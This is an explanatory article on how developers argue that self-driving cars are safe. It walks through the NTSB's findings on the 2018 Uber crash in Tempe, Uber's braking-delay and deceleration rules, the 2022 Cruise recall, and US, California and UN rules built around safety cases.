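# Safety arguments for self-driving cars after the Uber and Cruise crashes

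## What is a safety argument for a self-driving car, and who asks for one?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo driving itself in an Uber test struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking down until about a second before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

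On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then moved again, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise did not clearly tell its regulators about the dragging, and three weeks later California suspended the company's permits to run cars without a driver.

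Every developer of self-driving cars has to put them on public roads at some point before anyone can be sure how safe they are, as Uber and Cruise both did. A safety argument is the developer's reasoning for doing so. In it, the developer explains what it claims the car can do, in what conditions, and why anyone should believe the claim.

### The parts of an automated driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits. Cruise control and lane-keeping do not count, because the person behind the wheel is still the driver. These limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system to work in. In Tempe, according to the NTSB, Uber allowed testing by day and night, but only on routes it had already mapped in detail, off the highways, at no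 more than 45 mph, and in any weather short of heavy rain or snow.

Self-driving systems differ a good deal between companies, but Uber's 2018 system was fairly typical. The car had a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. The lidar could detect objects more than 100 metres away in every direction, while the radars reached 180 metres but only within a narrow beam. The system used its forward camera to read signs and traffic lights. Developers combine sensors because each type has weaknesses. Cameras work poorly in the dark, for instance, and radar measures speed well but shows shape poorly.

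Software then groups the raw readings into objects, classifies them and tracks them. Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and tracked it to work out its speed and heading.

Next, the car has to predict where objects will be so that it can plan around them. Uber's software did this for most objects by combining the path the object had taken so far with a likely goal based on its class. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal and treated them as standing still. So if the software mistakes a person for something else, it will probably also be wrong about where the person is going.

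The planning software chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of all the predicted paths, and continually updates both. Control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

Developers almost always build the classifier by machine learning. They show a neural network a very large number of labelled images and lidar scans, and adjust it until its answers match the labels. Prediction is usually learned too, from recordings of how road users have moved. Planning used to consist mostly of hand-written rules and calculations, but many systems now include learned parts, and some developers train one large network to do nearly everything between the cameras and the steering wheel. The control step is generally ordinary engineering. It is harder to argue that a learned classifier is safe because no programmer wrote down how it tells a bicycle from a pedestrian, so nobody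 can check the rule by reading it.

### Three ways to support a claim of safety

A developer that is still testing can concede that its ADS makes mistakes and argue that testing is safe because the human in the driver's seat can step in. Uber took this approach, and its procedures told safety operators to watch the road, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and intervene to prevent a collision. This argument needs evidence of how the company trains its operators, how long they spend in the seat, and whether anyone checks that they are paying attention. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Tempe crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had not properly recognised how easily attention lapses when someone supervises a machine that mostly works.

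This argument is no longer available once the driver's seat is empty, even if the car has remote assistance. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the legal text of the rules it adopted in 2026, a remote assistant may give a driverless car information or advice, or alert it that it needs to stop, but does not drive it. The rules have a separate term, "remote driver", for a person who brakes and steers from a distance.

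The developer can also point to its driving record, comparing its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. This measures what people care about, but it requires full counts of crashes and miles, and human figures for similar roads and for crashes of similar severity. These have not always been available. Under the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in June 2021, companies had to report crashes that caused injury or property damage if the ADS had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. By 15 May 2022, companies had reported 130 crashes, one of them with serious injuries. But NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) warned that companies did not have to report how many vehicles they ran or how far those vehicles went. Waymo, Transdev and Cruise had reported the most crashes, but nobody could tell from the counts alone whether they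 were the least safe or had driven the most.

A small number of test miles provides little evidence about how often a car will kill someone. California requires developers of ordinary-sized cars to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before moving to the next. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would almost certainly cover 50,000 miles without killing anyone, and a car a hundred times more dangerous would do so about 94 times in 100. Testing over that distance can still reveal a car that is bad at everyday driving.

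The third way is to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasted this approach with setting one fixed performance figure that every car must meet. A safety case can include the other two arguments, using crash records and operator training as evidence, but unlike them it requires the developer to set out the steps of the argument.

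In an invented example, a developer wants to show that its taxi will stop for people at a marked crosswalk in daylight, on a dry street with a 25 mph limit.

- The claim is that the taxi will stop short of any pedestrian who steps out when it is at least 30 metres away.
- The argument is a short calculation. At 25 mph the taxi covers 11.2 metres each second. If half a second passes between the pedestrian's first step and the moment the brakes bite, the taxi travels 5.6 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 11.2² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 9 metres, to stop. The total is about 15 metres, which leaves 15 to spare.
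- The evidence is whatever supports the numbers: logs from test drives that show the delay really is half a second, brake tests on dry asphalt, and track trials with a dummy that moves into the road.

The benefit is that someone who doubts the conclusion can see what to question. They can ask whether the logs include children or people in wheelchairs, and whether the half second holds if the software first takes the pedestrian for something else. If the real delay were two seconds, the taxi would need 31 metres and the claim would be false. The claim also doesn't cover a person who steps out from behind a parked van when the taxi is 10 metres away. A proper safety case needs another claim that does, perhaps that the taxi slows down when a van blocks its view of a crosswalk.

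In the van example, every part works as intended, and the danger comes from what the designers did not provide for. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, and a safety case has to address it as well as broken parts. The California DMV requires evidence on both, and on cybersecurity, day-to-day operations and the safety of the artificial intelligence. The department explained the AI requirement in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, writing that machine learning brings risks of its own. It also acknowledged that no single overarching safety standard for an ADS exists, so developers have to say which standards and methods they used. The department asks for a comprehensive description of the safety case and how the evidence supports it, but not for all the evidence.

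The smaller claims in a safety argument all support one top claim, and regulators do not agree on what that claim should be. In California, the top claim is that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. A bill on driverless trucks before Congress would require manufacturers to show that the truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* described a draft United Nations regulation that combined freedom from unreasonable risk with performance at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". That is a harder test than matching human drivers in general, because they include drunk and drowsy drivers.

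Three more terms come up often. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an ADS tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue, for example after a sensor fails. Despite its name, it need not be the least risky state available, so a car that has stopped itself in front of a fire station can meet the definition. A safety management system (SMS) is a company's formal arrangements for setting safety policy, managing risks, checking that its precautions work (safety assurance), and providing training and communication (safety promotion). A voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) is a public report that federal guidance has invited ADS developers to publish since 2017. No agency approves it, and developers are not required to publish one.

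### Who regulates what in the United States

No single body licenses self-driving cars in the United States. NHTSA, part of the federal Department of Transportation, regulates the vehicle. It writes safety standards, manufacturers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA can investigate suspected defects and force a recall. The standards cover things like brakes, lamps and mirrors, and as of September 2026 none tested whether an ADS can drive. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, reported that NHTSA was still working on a notice asking for public comment on the first standards of that kind. Their entry in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned rules, describes repeatable tests of particular driving skills. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim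 at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

A developer does have to ask NHTSA for an exemption before deploying a vehicle that doesn't meet an existing standard, such as some vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2026 NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under such an exemption. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced this and an update of the 2017 guidance. The updated guidance is meant to cover safety management systems, remote assistance and what a car does after a crash.

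The states regulate the use of the road through licensing, registration and traffic law. Fischer notes that the two jobs overlap, because a driverless car that breaks a traffic law may also have a defect. States have used their powers very differently. In 2018 Arizona had no process for examining the safety of a test programme before approving it, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the Tempe crash.

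Two California agencies regulate self-driving cars. The DMV issues permits for testing with a safety operator, then for testing without one, then for commercial deployment. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, it can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, operating area or weather conditions (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services, so a robotaxi company needs its permission as well. The DMV's new rules don't change the CPUC's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

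The NTSB investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them, and it does not assign blame. After the Tempe crash, it recommended that NHTSA require developers who test on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. Nearly seven years after that recommendation, in September 2026, NHTSA was preparing to replace its voluntary 2017 guidance with new guidance that would also be voluntary.

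California now requires a safety case, under rules that came after both crashes, but no federal law does. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would forbid the sale of an ADS unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case, which NHTSA could ask to see. A House panel advanced the bill within days. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles, so it might end California's requirement. By June, the two parties on the responsible committee had still not reached agreement.

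The truck bill had got further. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, reported a vote of 62 to 2 on 22 May. Despite the title, this was a committee vote, and the full House had not yet taken up the bill.

The United Nations moved faster than Congress, and on 24 June 2026 its forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules built around a safety case for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules also require manufacturers to run a safety management system that has passed an audit (UN News, 2026).

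## What happened in Tempe in 2018, and what did investigators find?

Elaine Herzberg began crossing North Mill Avenue just before 10 p.m. on a dry Sunday night, pushing her bicycle from the median towards the far side of the northbound lanes. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet up the road. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to it, but the median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath. Street lights lit the road. The Uber car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was coming up the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit.

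### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the approach from the car's own logs, which recorded how the software classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
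| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not identify a need to brake for Herzberg. The car had slowed from just under 45 mph to 43 only because its route turned right at the next junction. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do (action suppression). With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. Herzberg died at the scene.

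### Why the software never predicted her path

The failure was a functional insufficiency that arose from how several design choices worked together. Nothing in the car was broken. The radar detected Herzberg at about 350 feet, the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the system logged no sensor faults during the trip.

Uber's software relied on an object's past path as well as its class, but whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg's class changed repeatedly, and most changes erased the record of her speed and direction, so the software treated her as stationary.

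Whenever the software kept one class long enough to build up a new history, as it did 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact and at times in between, the goal it assigned made its prediction wrong. The goal for bicycles, as for vehicles, was to continue along their lane, so the software predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car, when she was walking across the lane.

The software treated objects in the "other" class as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Treating them as static did particular harm 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software classified Herzberg as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, there was no longer room to get past her.

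Even if Uber's software had classified the victim as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

Going by the lane widths, Herzberg covered about 30 feet of road in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. A system that kept all its position readings, whatever label it gave the object, would have had several seconds of data on something moving steadily towards the car's lane, and would not have needed subtle judgement about what she would do next.

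It is less clear why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributed this to the missing crosswalk. In another, it wrote that the software could identify pedestrians but had no jaywalking goal for them. If so, the missing crosswalk explains the bad prediction but not the bad classification. The investigators said little about the classification beyond remarking that identifying objects is hard for any ADS.

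Uber knew that people crossed midblock. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they "routinely" met jaywalkers, although the NTSB wrote "occasionally" elsewhere in the same report. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people stepping out away from crosswalks, but the software's list of goals did not include jaywalking. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

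Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning of the Tempe crash, and the software would have looked rather good if judged by that record alone. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, mostly from behind, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. The Uber car hit something in only two, a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other, after the operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

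### The operator and the phone

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to catch such mistakes. Vasquez had worked for the company since June 2017 and had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. Police identified it as "The Voice", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber not criminally liable*. A camera facing her showed that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it.

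Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been paying attention to the tablet used to log events. The tablet's records contained no interaction near the time of the crash.

The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had about 2 to 4 seconds to apply the brakes fully and still stop short of Herzberg. It accepted that even a good driver might have missed her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the system first detected her, because the car was still coming out of a curve and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond the travel lanes. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight, 243 feet away, and Herzberg had just entered the left lane. Police tests found that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, enough to stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. A driver would therefore have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds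 of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection.

The low end of that range looks cautious because it is roughly the time to impact minus the time needed to stop, and a braking car covers only half the distance it would at full speed. At 0.92 g, the car needs about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. That leaves 173 of the 243 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to notice her and react.

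The evidence on visibility is less certain. Four nights after the crash, a police officer in dark clothes stood near the median with a bicycle while a colleague drove the crash car towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see her from 637 feet, but she was easier to spot than Herzberg would have been, because the driver was looking for her and going 5 mph rather than 45. The car's video, in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, probably understates visibility, since investigators who visited at night found the road much better lit than it looked on film.

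Supervising a car also differs from driving one, because a safety operator who sees someone in the road may wait to find out whether the car will brake, instead of braking as a driver would. Uber's system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Researchers have studied this problem, called automation complacency, for decades. People monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB cited studies of simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation crashes, as well as its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. The research found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This is a problem for any developer whose safety argument relies on an operator, because the operator becomes a worse backup as the software improves, unless the company counteracts this.

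Uber did little to monitor its operators. Its cars had cameras pointed at them, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Through these few checks, Uber still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Using a phone while operating a vehicle was supposed to be a firing offence, but Uber fired nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

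The NTSB treated the operator's 39 minutes of watching a show as both misconduct and complacency. It described her 26.5-second look as deliberate distraction and the wider pattern as a typical effect of complacency. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, connected the two in a concurring statement, explaining her behavior by the 73 times she had made the same trip successfully.

### The protections Uber had removed

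Uber had removed two safeguards that might have helped on the night of the crash from its test programme and cars.

Volvo equipped the XC90 with City Safety, a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of an impending collision, and brake automatically if the driver did nothing. Volvo enabled Uber to set up its test cars so that City Safety switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize if both systems sent braking commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects, since it would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Switching off City Safety violated no federal standard, because none required automatic braking.

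Uber solved the technical problems within nine months. By the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo when each system would take priority. City Safety's warning and braking then stayed on while Uber's system drove.

Uber had also removed a protection by taking the second person out of its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried an operator behind the wheel and an "event tagger" in the passenger seat, who followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything odd. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and gave both jobs to the operator. The company told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez, who had started as a tagger, began working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

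After the change, the person watching the road sometimes had to look away from it to use the tablet. The change also removed a second observer and, probably more important here, a colleague. It's hard to imagine Vasquez streaming a television show for a whole shift with someone taking notes beside her. After the crash, Uber returned to two people and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

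In the NTSB's view, the danger of removing one safety layer depends on how good the remaining layers are. With City Safety off and the passenger seat empty, the remaining layers were software still in development and one operator whom nobody was checking.

### Would anything else have stopped the car?

Three tests tried to establish what would have happened with different equipment.

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle to allow for uncertainty about her movements. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

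Volvo ran this study on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function also covered speeds only up to 43 mph, and the real car was going slightly faster than that 1.4 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. A car travelling at 43 mph would still be going 15 mph, which is hard to reconcile with the study's impact speeds below 10 mph.

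Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars for motor insurers, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed track. The car either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed. *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided* (2018) reported that the trial took place in the dark. It also quoted David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, who said the Volvo system would have prevented or mitigated the crash but "was never given the opportunity to intervene". Thatcham's test is the best of the three because it used a real car and real sensors and came from an organisation that had built neither system. However, a dummy on a track is easier to detect than a person on a street with other things in view.

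Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the September 2018 version of its software, which it had changed to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to allow for a pedestrian crossing anywhere. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the impact.

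The replay result is encouraging about this crash but much less informative about others, because Uber's engineers had spent six months on the software knowing exactly how it had failed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, notes that the September version contained other changes, so the replay cannot show which change made the difference. When Uber resumed road testing, it drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so it had not shown on public roads that the new version could handle 45 mph traffic without braking for hazards that weren't there.

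Even with those caveats, the tests make it likely that Volvo's standard equipment would have saved Herzberg's life or at least made the impact much less severe. For this hazard, Uber's test car was therefore probably less safe than the one Volvo sold to the public.

### What the NTSB named as the cause

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported that the board voted 3–0 on the probable cause: the vehicle operator failed to monitor both the driving environment and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone."

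The board then listed contributing factors, three of which concerned Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with their complacency. It called all three "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that the board said strongly indicated impairment. The investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed, or assumed it would slow down for her.

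There is a reasonable case for putting Vasquez first on the list. Everyone involved expected experimental software to make mistakes, and her job was to catch them. She knew the rule about phones. If she had been watching the road, Herzberg would probably have lived. It is harder to be as confident that changing any single item on Uber's side, except perhaps City Safety, would have saved Herzberg.

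The human-factors website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB's conclusion directly contradicts the board's own analysis. After reviewing the research, the board wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, also did not seem to see the operator as the main problem. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he described the failings of both the operator and the software as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

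"Contradicts" is too strong, because it can be true both that people in general are bad at this task and that this particular person wasn't attempting it. But the order of the list matters less than what a developer can learn from it. An argument that testing is safe because an operator will intervene has to hold for all of a company's operators on all of their shifts. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and its rare checks had already found 18 across the company using phones. Restoring the second operator or watching the footage would have changed the odds of a crash for the whole fleet, whereas replacing Vasquez would have changed them only for one night.

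### The criminal cases

The NTSB does not assign blame, so the question of who was to blame went to Arizona prosecutors. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. This removed the conflict, and she returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She also recommended that police obtain an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the crash video "likely does not accurately depict the events".

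In 2020 Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates criticized the case for leaving out Vasquez's employer, the carmaker and whoever had designed the road.

Vasquez never stood trial on that charge. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino of the Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). LAist reported that the offence was an undesignated felony, so it could later be reclassified as a misdemeanour. Her plea meant that no jury heard the argument about how much of her inattention Uber should have expected.

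## Why was the Uber car designed to hold back from emergency braking?

Uber told the NTSB that it added the one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried that the software might detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car perform an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre.

Uber had good reason to worry about needless braking, which makes rear-end crashes more likely. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, other vehicles ran into the back of its self-driving test cars 25 times. Some of those drivers may have been careless, but this was the kind of crash Uber's engineers saw most often.

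### Missed detections and false positives

A braking system can fail to brake in time for a real hazard (a missed detection) or detect a hazard that is not there (a false positive), which may cause needless braking. Software can seldom be certain what its sensors have picked up, so engineers have to choose how confident it must be before the car brakes hard. If they set this threshold low, the car brakes for more real hazards, but it also stops more often for plastic bags, exhaust fumes and people who were always going to wait at the kerb.

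In an invented example, a car meets 100 real hazards over some distance, along with 10,000 harmless things that look a little like hazards.

| Confidence needed to brake hard | Real hazards caught | Real hazards missed | Needless hard stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 70 percent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 50 percent | 99 | 1 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 percent catches 15 more hazards but adds 90 needless stops, or six per extra hazard. Lowering it again to 50 percent catches only four more and adds 900 needless stops, or 225 per extra hazard. If one needless stop in 100 leads to a rear-end crash, the first change causes about one crash and prevents up to 15, while the second causes nine and prevents up to four.

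Even the move to 50 percent might be worth making, because hitting four pedestrians at 40 mph is much worse than denting nine bumpers. But that could change if some of the vehicles behind are motorcycles, so the comparison depends on how severe the crashes are as well as how many there are.

Engineers have other ways to reduce the harm from false positives. They can make the car wait to see whether a detection persists, because sensor errors often vanish within a fraction of a second. They can also limit how hard the car brakes, so that unnecessary braking is gentler. Uber did both, but each measure also weakens the car's response to real hazards. Better sensors and software can reduce both false positives and missed hazards, but improving them takes much longer than changing a setting.

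### Uber's limits on braking

Uber capped the car's deceleration at 7 m/s² (0.71 g), well below the 0.92 g that the car could achieve on that road. It also capped jerk, the rate at which braking builds, at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its permitted maximum.

If the car could avoid a collision within both caps, it adjusted its speed or path without delay. Otherwise, the software treated the situation as an emergency and started action suppression, a one-second period when the car did not brake while the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when this period began.

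If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software calculated whether braking within the caps could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the caps allowed. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had decided that the car should not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

These rules interacted badly because the closer a car gets to a stationary obstacle, the harder it must brake to stop in time. If a hazard already required braking at more than 7 m/s², it would require even harder braking after a second's delay, unless it had moved out of the way. In Tempe, going by the recorded speeds, the car needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop short of Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. One second later it needed about 46 m/s², several times what any ordinary car can do. So the car could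 brake promptly and firmly when it needed 6.9 m/s², but when it needed 7.1 m/s² it would do nothing for a second and then, most likely, slow gently.

There is a case for Uber's approach. An object detected suddenly at close range is more likely to be a sensor error than one the car has tracked from a distance, so it makes sense to be more sceptical of late alarms. Uber also had a person in the driver's seat to respond when an alarm was real.

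However, the sensors had been detecting Herzberg as something solid in the road for more than four seconds. If Uber had delayed braking only for newly detected objects, and had kept her earlier positions when the system changed her label, the delay would not have applied to her.

Uber's procedure also gave the operator little chance to help. The NTSB noted that Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software made an error or mislabelled something. The car held off braking to let the operator act, even though the operator was meant to wait until the danger was unmistakable.

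The NTSB criticized the delay less strongly than the rule against braking to soften a crash. It accepted that briefly suppressing a response "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a system under development will produce false alarms. But it thought the delay reduced safety, particularly in combination with that rule, which it formally found had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

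The board made no separate finding on the caps, mentioning them only when it criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Volvo had faced the same trade-off and still sold a car that braked hard for pedestrians. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, travelling at up to 37 mph, could avoid hitting an adult crossing the road.

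### What the limits cost in Tempe

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was going 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Based on the speeds in the log, it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact.

If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the square of its speed at impact would have been 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 60, which gives a speed of 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph.

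With the 5 m/s³ jerk cap, the braking would have built up too slowly to help much. After *t* seconds the car would have lost 2.5*t*² metres per second and travelled 19.3*t* − 5*t*³/6 metres. It would have covered the 22.3 metres to the pedestrian in 1.24 seconds, before reaching its maximum permitted braking. It would have hit her at about 35 mph.

With a jerk cap of 20 m/s³, the car would have taken 0.35 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². In that time it would have travelled 6.6 metres and slowed by 1.2 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 15.7 metres would have slowed it to about 23 mph.

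| Response when the software recognised the emergency | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking, jerk capped at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Immediate braking, jerk capped at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| Immediate braking at 7 m/s², no jerk cap | 17 mph |

The last row is a best case, because no brakes reach full force instantly. The two rows with jerk caps are slightly pessimistic, because they start from no braking when the car was already slowing gently for its turn. Allowing for that lowers 35 mph to about 31 and 23 mph to about 22. The calculation also leaves out Herzberg's walking. Braking would have given her more time to move. In the 17 mph case she would have walked roughly another 0.7 metres before the car reached her, so it might have struck her only a glancing blow or hit the back of the bicycle.

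Changing only one of Uber's rules would have done little to slow the car. Without the delay, the software would still have found that it could not avoid the crash within the caps, so it would have braked only gently, though the alert would have sounded a second earlier. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed braking to soften a crash, the car would have started braking about 3.5 metres from the pedestrian, and even instant braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph. If Uber had removed both the delay and the rule against braking to soften a crash but kept the original jerk cap, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

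Uber eventually changed all of these restrictions. It shortened the delay in stages, testing the effect each time, and then removed it. It raised the jerk cap to 20 m/s³ and allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe. These changes would have reduced the harm from recognising Herzberg late, but the software would not have recognised her any sooner.

### When cars brake too readily

Cruise's driverless taxis had the opposite problem. On 3 June 2022 one of them began an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's "reflexive planner", a safety feature, predicted that this car would turn right, into the taxi's path, and braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The car went straight instead and hit the taxi's rear right side.

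The hazard was real, so this was not strictly a false positive, but the prediction was wrong and the sudden stop left the taxi standing in the junction. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the recall notice it filed with NHTSA for 80 vehicles, Cruise argued that the software had chosen the one of two risks that was less likely to cause a serious collision. Police put most of the blame on the other driver. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a fuller version of the filing, Cruise said it had agreed to file at NHTSA's suggestion.

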